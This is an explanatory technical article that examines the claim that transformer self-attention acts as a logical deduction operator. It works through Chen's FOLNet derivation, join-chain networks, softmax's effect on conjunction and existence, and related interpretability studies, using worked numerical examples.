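# Self-attention as a logic operator, and whether this explains why transformers reason well

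## What does it mean to call self-attention a logic operator?

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use self-attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Self-attention does this by computing a weighted average. In 2022 and 2023, two papers argued that this average has the form of a step of logical deduction, such as inferring "Ana is a US citizen" from "Ana was born in Boston" and "Boston is in the USA".

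The more ambitious of the two came from Jianshu Chen's 2023 ICLR paper, *Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias*. Chen, then at Tencent AI Lab, built FOLNet (First-Order Logic Network), a network designed to follow the rules of first-order logic. It uses seven "neural logic operators", each a differentiable operation that approximates one kind of inference step. Two of them combined give self-attention. Chen wrote in the abstract that this "probably explains" the strong reasoning performance of transformers, but in the introduction that it "might partially explain" it. The second claim is much weaker, and it fits better with the rest of the introduction, where Chen also credits model size and training data for the success of transformers.

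A year earlier, Jianshu Chen and two co-authors had reached a similar interpretation of attention by a different route in *Join-Chain Network* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2022). They offered it as a reason why transformers succeed at language understanding, but made no claim about why transformers reason well.

### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers. Each layer applies self-attention, then a feed-forward network.

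Self-attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for that pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for each token is the average of the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

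$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows down. For a single token $i$ the same thing looks simpler:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

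The weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much of token $j$'s value goes into the new vector for token $i$. Training fixes the three matrices, but the weights change with every text because they depend on the tokens. In models that generate text, a mask removes later tokens from the sum, so each token's new vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

A layer runs in parallel several of these operations, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight per layer. Vaswani and colleagues used several because a single average mixes information that separate heads can keep apart.

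The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only part of a transformer where one token's vector can affect another's. If a text says in one sentence that Ana was born in Boston and gives Boston's location in the next, some attention head has to bring the two facts together before the model can use both. This is true whether or not we interpret attention as a logic operator.

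Each head and each feed-forward layer adds its output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A result that one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. This fits the view of a transformer as a reasoner that accumulates conclusions.

### Facts, rules and chains of rules

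The logical side needs only a few notions. A predicate is a property of one object or a relation between two that can be true or false. "Is in the USA" is a unary predicate, with room for one object; "was born in" is binary, with room for two. Chen's own illustration of the match with attention uses a toy rule about citizenship, which leaves out most of the actual law:

$$\text{Citizen}(x) \leftarrow \text{BornIn}(x,y) \wedge \text{InUSA}(y)$$

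The arrow means "if" and the wedge means "and", so the rule means that $x$ is a US citizen if $x$ was born in $y$ and $y$ is in the USA. This is a Horn clause, an if-then rule with one conclusion and a conjunction of premises. Substituting Ana for $x$ and Boston for $y$ turns the rule into a statement about two particular objects. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows by modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B".

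The letter $y$ appears in the premises and not in the conclusion. Ana's citizenship does not depend on which American town she was born in, only on there being one. *Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) spells out the general equivalence: a rule that holds for all $x$ and $y$ is the same as a rule for all $x$ whose premise begins "there exists a $y$ such that". The symbol for "there exists" is $\exists$, the existential quantifier, so the premise becomes

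$$\exists y\; \text{BornIn}(x,y) \wedge \text{InUSA}(y)$$

Zhang and colleagues call this operation a join. It makes a property true of $x$ when some $y$ is related to $x$ and has a given property. Over a finite list of objects, "there exists" is a long "or": Ana was born in Boston and Boston is in the USA, or Ana was born in Lima and Lima is in the USA, and so on. Attention also works over a finite list, with one term for each token in the text.

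Interesting deductions take more than one step. We can add a second rule that a US citizen can hold a US passport. Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats. The first round shows that Ana is a citizen, and the second shows that she can hold a passport. Backward chaining starts from the goal, in this case finding out whether Ana can hold a passport, and works back through the rules to facts that would settle it.

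Chen maps forward chaining onto the layers of the network, one round per layer. The only starting facts are which vocabulary item each token is and how far apart any two tokens are. Everything else is deduced from them. In a question-answering model, the last layer would deduce a property such as "the answer starts at this token". In a model that generates text, it would deduce the identity of the next token, so on this account every word a chatbot prints is the result of a deduction with as many steps as the model has layers.

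Predicates are true or false, but networks compute with real numbers, so Chen uses logits to represent predicates. The logit of a statement is the logarithm of the odds that it is true, so a logit $u$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-u})$. A logit of zero means a probability of one half, a large positive logit means the statement is almost certainly true, and changing the sign negates the statement. Each number in a token's vector is then the logit of a statement about that token.

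### The citizenship rule as attention

Tokens are the objects. The attention weight from $x$ to $y$ represents the relation BornIn, the value at $y$ holds the logit of InUSA, and the output at $x$ is the logit of Citizen.

Suppose a text mentions Boston, then Lima, then Ana, and leave its other tokens aside. A head that tracks birthplaces might give the pair Ana–Boston a score of 4, and Ana–Lima and Ana–Ana a score of 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.965 for Boston and 0.018 for each of the others. Let the value for "is in the USA" be 4 at Boston, −4 at Lima and 0 at Ana. The output at Ana is then

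$$0.965 \times 4 + 0.018 \times (-4) + 0.018 \times 0 \approx 3.8$$

which is a probability of about 98% that Ana is a US citizen. Swap the scores, so that Ana was born in Lima, and the output drops to −3.8, or about 2%. (A strict logician would object to the second number. The rule gives one way to become a citizen and leaves open whether there are others, so a birth in Lima should settle nothing. The arithmetic treats "if" as "if and only if".)

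In FOLNet, an operator that Chen calls "join" computes the weighted sum, and a second, "assoc", computes the scores. A third, "bool", combines several properties of one object, as in "edible if it is a mushroom and not toxic", and has the same architecture as a transformer's feed-forward layer. So even on Chen's account, attention performs only some of the logical operations.

Attention most closely matches a logic operator when its weights are all or nothing. *Transformers with unique-hard attention*, a chapter of university course notes, treats a simplified transformer in which each token attends to exactly one position. The output of attention then translates directly into a "there exists" formula, meaning that there is some position $j$ that $i$ attends to and that has the value in question. Real transformers spread their weights over many positions, so the translation has to be justified.

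### Resemblance, mechanism, explanation

"Self-attention is a logic operator, which explains why transformers reason well" contains three claims.

The resemblance claim is that the attention formula has the form of a logical operation. This claim can be assessed without a trained model, by stating assumptions about what the vectors stand for and how truth is expressed as a number, then checking whether the formula follows and whether the assumptions are reasonable.

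The mechanism claim is that trained transformers carry out deduction steps through attention. This claim concerns what an actual model computes, and it does not follow from the resemblance claim. The simplest reason is that a transformer with random weights has the same formula as a trained one but cannot deduce anything.

The formula fits other descriptions equally well. Elhage and colleagues say an attention head's basic action is to move information from one token to another, choosing the source separately from what to move. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes it as reading and writing by content, like looking up an entry in a store. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses word sense as its guiding example, where neighbours such as "river" or "deposit" settle what an ambiguous word means. None of these descriptions needs premises or conclusions. In the calculation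 above, the 4 at Boston meant "is in the USA" only because it was labelled that way. If the label had been "is a common word", the head would have done the same sum and deduced nothing about Ana.

Even when a model performs a logical task, the formula doesn't show which part performs it. Shin and Matzinger (2025), in *Is logical analysis performed by transformers taking place in self-attention*, built one-layer transformers by hand to report each token's grammatical category together with that of the token before it. In one construction, which leaves out softmax, attention only retrieves the previous token's category, doubled to mark which came first, and adds it to the current token's vector. The feed-forward layer then identifies the pair from the sum. In another, the product of query and key itself identifies the pair, and the later steps only discard pairs of tokens that are not neighbours.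 In Ana's case, a head might copy "Boston" to her position, where a feed-forward layer that has stored the fact that Boston is American could use it to produce the conclusion. The deduction would then depend on attention but take place in the feed-forward layer.

Evidence for the mechanism claim has to come from inside trained models, and mostly from interventions. Ablation switches off a part of a model, such as one head, to measure what is lost. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value the same part had on a different input, to see whether the output depends on it. In the running example, a researcher would give a model one text in which Ana was born in Lima and another in which she was born in Boston, then copy the output of a single head from the second run into the first. If the model now answers that Ana is a US citizen, that head carries information the answer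 depends on. A circuit is a small set of heads and layers that such interventions show to produce a given behaviour. *A Implies B* (2024) searches for a circuit in language models that solve propositional logic problems.

High attention weights from Ana to Boston would be much weaker evidence, since we would also see them if the fetching account were true. Familiar facts also make correct answers harder to interpret, because a model trained on many texts with "Boston" next to "American" may answer from association, without applying a rule. Tests can avoid this problem by using invented names and rules that are stated only in the prompt.

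The explanation claim is that transformers reason well because attention has a logical character. It is the hardest of the three claims to support, because it requires a comparison with how well transformers would reason if attention lacked this character and everything else stayed the same. The relevant experiments replace or restrict attention while holding data, size and training fixed, or they compare transformers with other architectures. Chen's main experiments compare architectures, and FOLNet scores higher than transformers such as BERT on benchmarks of language understanding. But these experiments show what more logical operators add to a network, not whether the two operators already in attention are responsible for transformers' existing abilities.

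Even if researchers found a head applying the citizenship rule as in the calculation, the explanation claim could still be false. The head may have learned the rule because the training text is full of such inferences, and a network without attention might learn it from the same text by other means. A logical reading also cannot by itself distinguish transformers from other architectures, because a network without attention can have one too. Tarau (2026), in *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication*, derives a recurrent network from logic. This network has no attention and updates one running state token by token, and Tarau reads each update as an application of modus ponens. Tarau tested the network by having it memorise books, so there is no sign that it reasons well.

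An account of what attention does within one pass through the layers also covers only part of the reasoning that needs explaining. Chen cites two papers from 2022 for the strong performance of transformers, and one of them, by Jason Wei and colleagues, is about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. When a model writes "Boston is in the USA, so Ana is a citizen", that sentence becomes part of the input for the next one. Part of the deduction then runs through the text, and the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

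Some of the three claims could be true even if others are false. Trained models could deduce through attention in a way nobody has derived, even if the existing derivation rests on poor assumptions. The explanation claim is more dependent on the others. If trained transformers do not carry out deduction steps through attention, it is unclear how attention's logical form would make them reason well.

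## How is self-attention derived from rules of logic, and does the derivation hold?

Chen derives attention by first turning the premises of a rule into a weighted sum of logits, then turning that sum into a conclusion. The derivation works for a rule with one premise, but with several premises the sum no longer behaves like "and", because strong evidence for one premise can outweigh strong evidence against another.

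### From premises to a weighted sum

The starting point is a general rule with conclusion $Q$ and a list of possible premises $P_1, \ldots, P_M$:

$$Q \leftarrow \Big(\bigwedge_{m \in \mathcal{M}_+} P_m\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{m \in \mathcal{M}_-} \neg P_m\Big)$$

$Q$ follows if every premise in the set $\mathcal{M}_+$ is true and every premise in $\mathcal{M}_-$ is false. The rule does not depend on any other premises. (Strictly, a rule with negated premises is not a Horn clause, but this does not affect the derivation below.) The right-hand side is the body of the rule, and we first need the probability that it is true.

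Each premise has a logit $v_m$, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-v_m})$. Chen assumes that the premises are independent of each other, which makes the probability of the body a simple product. For a rule with two premises and logits $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)}}$$

Independence is a strong assumption for statements in one text. For example, if Boston is in the USA, so is Massachusetts. The problem gets worse with depth, because from the second layer on, the premises are conclusions that the network has drawn from the same tokens. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved that networks trained to respect logical constraints under this assumption tend to be overconfident and cannot represent uncertainty over several valid options. *Challenges, Opportunities,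 and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) objects that independence is a modelling choice, not a general requirement. In DeepProbLog, for example, a logic programming language with neural predictions, the basic random choices are independent, but rules can still express dependence through shared causes. FOLNet has no way to do this, because it keeps one number per statement and doesn't record which statements share a cause.

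The next step is the most consequential one. Chen drops the two middle terms of the denominator, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{-b}$, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}$$

This is the probability whose logit is $a+b$, so the logit of the body is now the sum of the logits of the premises. Removing positive terms from the denominator makes the fraction larger, so the sum is an upper bound on the exact logit. The same approximation works for any number of premises, with a minus sign in front of the logit of each negated one.

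So far the rule is fixed, but a network has to learn its rules by gradient descent, which needs quantities that can change gradually. Chen therefore makes the rule random. Each premise now has some probability of appearing in the rule as it stands, some probability of appearing negated, and some probability of not appearing. Chen assumes that these choices are independent of whether the premises are true, and averages over them. An average of probabilities of this form has no simple formula, so Chen moves the averaging inside the sigmoid, the function that turns logits into probabilities. This is accurate when the rule is nearly certain and inaccurate when it isn't. The upper bound also becomes an approximation at this point, although the derivation contains no argument that the bound is close. The result is

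$$z = \sum_m \kappa_m v_m, \qquad \kappa_m = \Pr(P_m \text{ appears plain}) - \Pr(P_m \text{ appears negated})$$

A weight $\kappa_m$ of 1 means that the premise is certainly part of the rule, and −1 means that its negation is. For many rules, the weights form a matrix $K$, which Chen calls the kernel, and the calculation becomes $z = Kv$.

### From the body to the conclusion

The number $z$ is the logit of the body, and modus ponens has to turn it into a logit for $Q$. In logic, "$Q$ if $P$" means "$Q$ or not $P$", which rules out only the case where $P$ is true and $Q$ false. Chen assumes that without the rule, $Q$ would have a probability of one half whether or not the body is true. With the rule, $Q$ is certain if the body is true and remains at one half if it is false. If the body has probability $p$, the conclusion therefore has probability $(1+p)/2$, and its logit is

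$$u = \ln(1 + 2e^{z})$$

This function is never negative. In the earlier calculation about Ana, it raises the probability that she is a citizen from 98% to 99% if she was born in Boston, and from 2% to 51% if she was born in Lima. The second change answers the strict logician's objection to the 2%.

This step is slightly inconsistent. If $Q$ has an even chance of being true whether or not the body is true, then the rule "$Q$ or not $P$" holds half the time when the body is true and always when it is false. The rule holding is therefore evidence against the body, yet Chen also assumes the two are independent. A consistent calculation gives $1/(2-p)$ instead of $(1+p)/2$. The two formulas never differ by more than nine percentage points, so the inconsistency matters little.

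Attention has no function like $\ln(1+2e^z)$ after its weighted sum. Chen removes this function by reading "if" as "if and only if", which gives a rule's conclusion the same logit as its body. Chen also shows that $\text{ReLU}(z + \ln 2)$ approximates the function well. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a standard part of feed-forward layers. An ordinary rule, with its one-way "if", therefore looks more like a feed-forward layer than like attention.

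### Seven operators

FOLNet stores two kinds of logits, one for properties of single tokens and one for relations between two tokens. A fully general kernel for deducing relations from relations would need a separate weight for every combination of four tokens and two relations. With the 128 tokens and 64 relations that Chen used in pretraining, it would need more than a trillion weights.

So Chen restricts each kernel to depend on one or two tokens, and each sum to run over only one index, either the tokens or the properties. This leaves seven operations. In the table, $K$ is the kernel, $v$ holds the premises, $h$ is the attention head, and $s$ and $w$ number the properties.

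| Operator | Formula | Softmax on kernel | Chen's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| bool | $u_{hs}(x)=\sum_w K_{hw}(x)\,v_{ws}(x)$ | no | $x$ is edible if it is a mushroom and not toxic |
| join | $u_{hs}(x)=\sum_a K_h(x,a)\,v_{hs}(a)$ | yes | $x$ is a US citizen if born in a place in the USA |
| cjoin | $u_{hs}(x)=\sum_a K_{hs}(a)\,v_h(x,a)$ | yes | like join, with kernel and premise swapped |
| mu | $u_{hs}(x)=\sum_a K_h(x,a)\,v_s(x,a)$ | yes | $x$ has a job if $x$ applied to $a$ and has an offer from $a$ |
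| assoc | $u_h(x,y)=\sum_w K_{hw}(x)\,v_{hw}(y)$ | no | $x$ and $y$ are in the same state if one is San Francisco and the other Los Angeles |
| prod | $u_h(x,y)=\sum_w K_{hw}(x)\,v_w(x,y)$ | no | $x$ graduated from $y$ if $x$ graduated and studied at $y$ |
| trans | $u_h(x,y)=\sum_a K_h(x,a)\,v_h(a,y)$ | yes | $x$ is a grandfather of $y$ if $x$ is the father of a parent of $y$ |

Self-attention consists of the operator assoc, which gives the attention scores, followed by a softmax and then the operator join. Two more operators, mu and prod, generalise a common method of encoding how far apart two tokens are.

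The restrictions limit attention to a narrow kind of rule. In join, the premises for a property of $x$ are the same-numbered property of other tokens, and all the properties in a head (64 of them in the smaller FOLNet) must share one set of weights. If a head follows the relation "born in" for one property, it must therefore follow it for all the others.

One can derive this table without using logic. It lists the ways to multiply arrays indexed by tokens and pairs of tokens under Chen's restrictions, and the list is the same whatever the numbers represent. Logic enters only through the claim that a weighted sum of logits approximates a conjunction, and that claim is easy to check.

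### A false premise gets outvoted

In a hypothetical country, a child is a citizen exactly when both parents are. Ana's parents are Ben and Clara. The logit for Ben's citizenship is 4, a probability of 0.98, and the logit for Clara's is −2, a probability of 0.12. If the two are independent, the probability that Ana is a citizen is 0.98 × 0.12, or about 0.12. The formula instead adds the logits to get 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

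The terms that Chen dropped account for the whole error. The four terms of the denominator correspond to the four possible states of affairs:

- both parents are citizens (probability 0.117)
- only Ben is (0.865)
- only Clara is (0.002)
- neither is (0.016)

The dropped terms are the two cases in which one premise is true and the other false, and here they make up 87% of the probability. The formula computes the chance that both parents are citizens given that either both are or neither is, which is 0.117/(0.117 + 0.016), or 0.88. But a rule with two premises needs an "and" precisely for the cases in which only one is true.

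Adding logits is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence about the same claim, which is a different problem from computing "and". *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who added log-odds in this way at Bletchley Park. Starting from even odds, if one piece of evidence on its own made a claim 98% likely and another made it 12% likely, together they would make it 88% likely. As Coppola notes, equally strong evidence for and against a claim cancels to 50%, whereas "true and false" is false. Ben's citizenship and Clara's are separate facts, so evidence that one is a citizen can't make up for a lack of evidence that the other is.

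Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2021), in *Logical Activation Functions*, worked out what "and" should look like for independent logits. Their exact formula is expensive to compute, so they give a simple approximation:

$$\text{AND}(a,b) \approx \begin{cases} a+b & \text{if both are negative} \\ \min(a,b) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Chen's sum therefore approximates a conjunction well only when both premises are probably false. When both are probably true, it is closer to "or". When one premise is likely and the other unlikely, the minimum of the two logits is a better approximation. For Ben and Clara, the minimum is −2 and the exact logit is −2.02.

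The table compares the probability of the conjunction under four methods. "Average" is the mean of the logits, which attention computes when it weights all premises equally.

| Logits of the premises | Exact "and" | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ten premises at 2.2 | 0.35 | over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

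In the last row, each of the ten premises is 90% likely, but small doubts add up, so they are probably not all true. The sum nevertheless makes their conjunction nearly certain, while the average and the minimum don't depend on the number of premises.

Chen's bound also fails for a rule with no premises. The body of such a rule is trivially true, so its probability is 1, but an empty sum gives a logit of zero, or a probability of one half, which is too low to be an upper bound. This case matters because Chen's rules are random, and a random rule can have no premises unless the choices of premises depend on each other in some way.

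### What softmax does to the rule

The derivation does not produce a softmax. The kernel entries are differences between probabilities, so they must lie between −1 and 1, and Chen applies softmax to the kernel of join as an extra step. Chen does not apply it to the kernel of assoc, whose entries can be any size. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, and both properties change which rules a head can express.

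The rule that both parents must be citizens needs a weight of 1 on Ben and 1 on Clara, but softmax can only give each a half. If no premise ever appears negated, weights that sum to one mean that the rule has one premise on average. Half-weights then describe a rule that requires Ben's citizenship half the time and Clara's the other half, and the probability that such a rule is satisfied is 0.55. Attention instead averages the logits, which gives a logit of 1, or a probability of 0.73. The two results differ because attention averages before applying the sigmoid rather than after. The value matrix could make up for the half-weights by doubling all the logits, but that only restores the sum of the original logits, which gives a probability of 0.88.

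An average always lies between the smallest and largest of its inputs. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) states the vector version, that a head's output cannot leave the convex hull of the value vectors. A conjunction, however, is never more likely than its least likely premise. So if the values are the logits of the premises and the weights are spread over premises with different logits, attention always overestimates the probability of the conjunction.

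*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem with a network built for logical reasoning. The network takes the minimum of a statement's probabilities over the objects to test whether it holds for all of them, and the maximum to test whether it holds for some object. Attention takes an average, which falls between the minimum used for "all" and the maximum used for "some".

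Chen's account doesn't make clear whether join means "every" or "some". The derivation treats the sum as a conjunction of premises. In join, the sum runs over tokens, so the citizenship rule requires every place where Ana was born to be in the USA. But Chen took the name "join" from a formal language in which the operation means "some", as it does for Zhang and colleagues. The difference doesn't affect this example, because nobody is born in two places, but it would matter for a relation like "has lived in".

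These problems disappear when all the weight is on a single token, because the minimum, maximum and average are then the same and, as Chen points out, the upper bound becomes exact. But the output is then just the value at that token, so attention hasn't conjoined anything. For example, when Ana's token attends only to Boston, attention copies Boston's logit for "is in the USA" to Ana, where it counts as the logit for "is a US citizen".

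The rule has two premises, "Ana was born in Boston" and "Boston is in the USA". The attention weight doesn't properly test the first, because softmax only compares scores. In the earlier calculation, the pair Ana–Boston had a score of 4 and the other two pairs had 0. Subtracting 14 from all three scores leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the Ana–Boston score to −10. On Chen's account the output of assoc is a logit, so this score means that Ana was almost certainly not born in Boston. The head still gives 98% confidence that she is a US citizen, because Boston is less implausible than the alternatives.

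*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) describes the same limit in another way, saying that a softmax head has no easy way to output nothing. If no token in the text is Ana's birthplace, the head must still assign her token's attention weight to some tokens. It can output almost nothing if one token has a value near zero and receives the weight whenever there is no good match. Training would have to produce that arrangement, since it isn't built into the formula.

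### Negation is easier to rescue

In Chen's kernel, a negative weight marks a premise that is more likely to appear negated than unnegated. Softmax weights are never negative, so a single head cannot apply a rule that requires Ben to be a citizen and Clara not to be. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) proves more generally that if a single head averages one fixed number per token, no choice of query and key matrices makes it compute, on every input, a fixed mixture with a negative weight or with weights that do not sum to one.

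This hardly limits a transformer, because its other matrices can supply the minus sign. A head's value matrix can produce the logit of "not a citizen" instead of "a citizen", which negates all of the head's premises at once. For a mixed rule, one head can add Ben's logit and another can subtract Clara's. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that multiplying all softmax weights by −1 barely changed a language model's validation loss, as we would expect if the other matrices can compensate for the sign change.

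In *Differential Backpack Language Models*, Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether allowing only positive weights hurts a model. They used Backpack models, which predict the next word from a weighted sum of fixed vectors for word senses, with no value matrix that could change a sign. A Backpack can give the river sense of "bank" a small weight in a text about finance, but cannot subtract it to make a word less likely. They replaced the softmax weights with the difference between two sets of softmax weights, so that some could be negative. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 24.60 to 23.52. In an ordinary transformer of the same size, such weights made almost no difference (21.00 against 21.09).

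Trained language models do use attention for negation, though not mainly by subtracting. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that attention in the middle layers builds a representation of the negated phrase. The same layers also weakly suppress words related to the positive answer, such as "Europeans" when the phrase is "not Europe".

### Are trained value vectors logits of anything?

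All the calculations above assume that a value vector holds logits. In FOLNet this is an interpretation. Chen trained the network to fill in masked words and to recognise which sentences belong together, and neither task ties any number inside the network to a particular statement.

At the output of a language model, the reading is close to literally true. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one word against the other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, extended this to concepts such as topic or sentiment. They suppose that hidden concepts with discrete values generate the text. If a text and its next word almost determine the concepts, and some further conditions hold, then the final vector $f(x)$ that a well-trained model computes for a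 text $x$ is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where $c_i$ runs over all combinations of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed. For a single yes-or-no concept, the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly its logit. A related theorem in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) starts from the log-odds: a model that has learned the correct log-odds of a concept, whatever the rest of the context, represents that concept linearly.

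The matrix $A$ mixes the log-probabilities together, so no single coordinate of the vector needs to be a logit. Chen only needs some linear combination of the value vector's coordinates to be a logit, because averaging the vectors and then taking that combination gives the same result as taking it for each vector and then averaging. The harder problem is that the theorem of Liu and colleagues is about a model's final vectors, and most value vectors come from much earlier layers.

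Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined value vectors themselves. They trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with three hidden states, where the best possible predictor keeps track of the probability of each state. The value vectors, after the head's output matrix, fell into three clusters, one per symbol, at the corners of a triangle. The positions matched a formula for how much seeing one symbol, at a given distance, changes the probability of each state:

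$$\Pr(\text{state} \mid \text{symbol}) - \Pr(\text{state})$$

The values in these models are changes in probability rather than in log-odds, and adding up such changes does not give the correct probabilities. The attention weights depended almost entirely on distance and hardly at all on which symbols the sequence contained. After attention, the vectors had a visibly different geometry from the correct one, but the feed-forward layer then transformed them to match it closely.

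*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies a task that suits log-odds better. A hidden cause has two possible values, and each of two visible effects matches it with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the context. At 80%, one effect gives the cause a logit of about 1.4. Two effects that agree should give 2.8, and two that disagree should give zero. The researchers trained 45 tiny models with 4,051 parameters each and found that a coordinate for the direction of the evidence emerges after attention. Agreeing effects shift this coordinate, and conflicting effects cancel out.

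Averaging gives the same result for one piece of evidence as for two that agree, since the mean of 1.4 and 1.4 is 1.4. In these models, the final layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, provides the count of pieces of evidence. The models pool evidence about one fact, as Turing and Good did. Pooling is correct for this task, and it is the operation Chen's formula describes best. A model that treated the two effects as premises of a conjunction would not return to even odds when they disagree.

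### The best case for the derivation

Chen presents the formula as an approximation for designing a network, and it can be useful for that even if its derivation is loose. Chen also leaves conjunctions of a token's properties to the bool operator, which in practice is a feed-forward layer rather than the weighted sum in the table. Chen chose the feed-forward layer to keep the comparison with transformers fair.

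With a feed-forward layer, the rule about Ana's parents is no longer a problem. One head can copy Ben's logit $a$ to Ana's token, and another can copy Clara's logit $b$ to a different part of the same vector. A single unit of the feed-forward layer then suffices to compute the minimum:

$$\min(a,b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

For Ben and Clara this is 4 − 6 = −2, which correctly gives a low probability of 0.12. A whole transformer layer can therefore apply a rule with two premises, so the layer can still be viewed as a logic operator. But attention only retrieves the premises, and the feed-forward layer computes the "and".

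Attention can also compute a conjunction by itself, but the derivation excludes this because Chen assumes that the choice of premises doesn't depend on whether they are true. In a real transformer, keys and values come from the same token vectors, so the attention score can depend on the truth of a premise. Suppose a head attends only to Ana's parents, and each parent's score is minus the logit of their citizenship. Ben's score is then −4 and Clara's is 2. Softmax puts 99.8% of the weight on Clara's citizenship, the weaker premise, so the output is −1.99, which is close to that premise's logit of −2 and corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

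This would be a real "and" inside attention, and intervention experiments could detect it. Such a head would attend to Clara when she is the parent without citizenship and to Ben when he is. A head that only follows the relation "parent of" would attend to both in either case.

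## Do other logical readings of attention agree with each other?

The readings disagree even about which logical operation the sum over tokens performs. Chen treats it as "and", but a year earlier Zhang and colleagues, including Chen, had treated it as "or". Other authors interpret it as a lookup of rules or an update of probabilities, or find no logical connective in it. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the numbers in a transformer stand for, and the attention formula doesn't determine which assumption is right.

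### Attention as "there exists"

Zhang and colleagues start from the join, in which $W$ is a relation and $P$ a property. In a text with $S$ tokens, it is a long "or":

$$\exists y\; W(x,y)\wedge P(y) \;=\; \bigvee_{s=1}^{S} W(x,x_s)\wedge P(x_s)$$

An attention head multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. If multiplication means "and", addition means "or", the weights represent a relation between tokens, and the values represent a property of tokens, then this sum matches, term by term, the logical formula for "some related token has the property".

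The numbers here are probabilities, not logits. Multiplying the probabilities of two independent statements gives the exact probability that both are true. Adding them gives only an upper limit, called the union bound, on the probability that at least one is true. If two independent statements each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 51%, but the sum is 60%. So on this account, attention computes "and" exactly and "or" approximately.

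Joins can be chained. Take the statement that Ana has a parent who was born in the USA:

$$\exists y\; \text{Parent}(x,y) \wedge \big(\exists z\; \text{BornIn}(y,z)\wedge \text{InUSA}(z)\big)$$

One layer identifies the people born in the USA, and the next checks whether any of them is a parent of Ana. The network's skip connections, which work like a transformer's residual stream, keep earlier results available. We can add a second condition, that Ana works for a French company. If we draw each object as a point and each relation as a line, the formula is a tree with Ana at the root. One branch runs through her parent to a birthplace, and the other leads to her employer.

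Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is that a join-chain network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer can express every tree-shaped formula of height at most $L$ with at most $H$ leaves. The formula about Ana has height two and two leaves, the birthplace and the employer, so two layers with two heads each are enough. The theorem also covers an "or" of several trees, as long as they have at most $H$ leaves in total.

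The theorem doesn't cover formulas with loops, such as the one for "Ana was born in the same town as her mother", in which Ana, her mother and the town form a triangle. It also assumes that every relation is a function of the single-token properties that the network receives as input. That is a strong assumption for ordinary text. Whether Ana was born in Boston depends on the sentence that connects the two names, and can't be determined from either name alone.

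Zhang and colleagues suggest that later layers might need fewer heads, because fewer joins remain near the root of their trees, but they did not test this. A more serious gap in the resemblance claim is that they match the join to a matrix of attention weights without considering the softmax that produces those weights.

### Softmax turns existence into a proportion

Suppose Ana has lived in three towns, and an attention head for the relation "has lived in" gives the three town tokens equally high scores and all other tokens very low scores. Softmax then gives each town a weight of one third. Let a town's value be 1 if it is in the USA and 0 if it isn't.

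The output is 0.33 if only one of the three towns is American and 1 if all three are. "Ana has lived in the USA" is true in both cases, so a head that computed "there exists" would always output 1 here. Attention instead computes the share of Ana's towns that are American.

Reading attention as a union bound also fails. A union bound is never lower than the true probability, but here the output is 0.33 and the true probability is 1. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so when the relation certainly holds for every token that receives weight, attention gives a lower bound on the probability of "there exists" rather than an upper bound.

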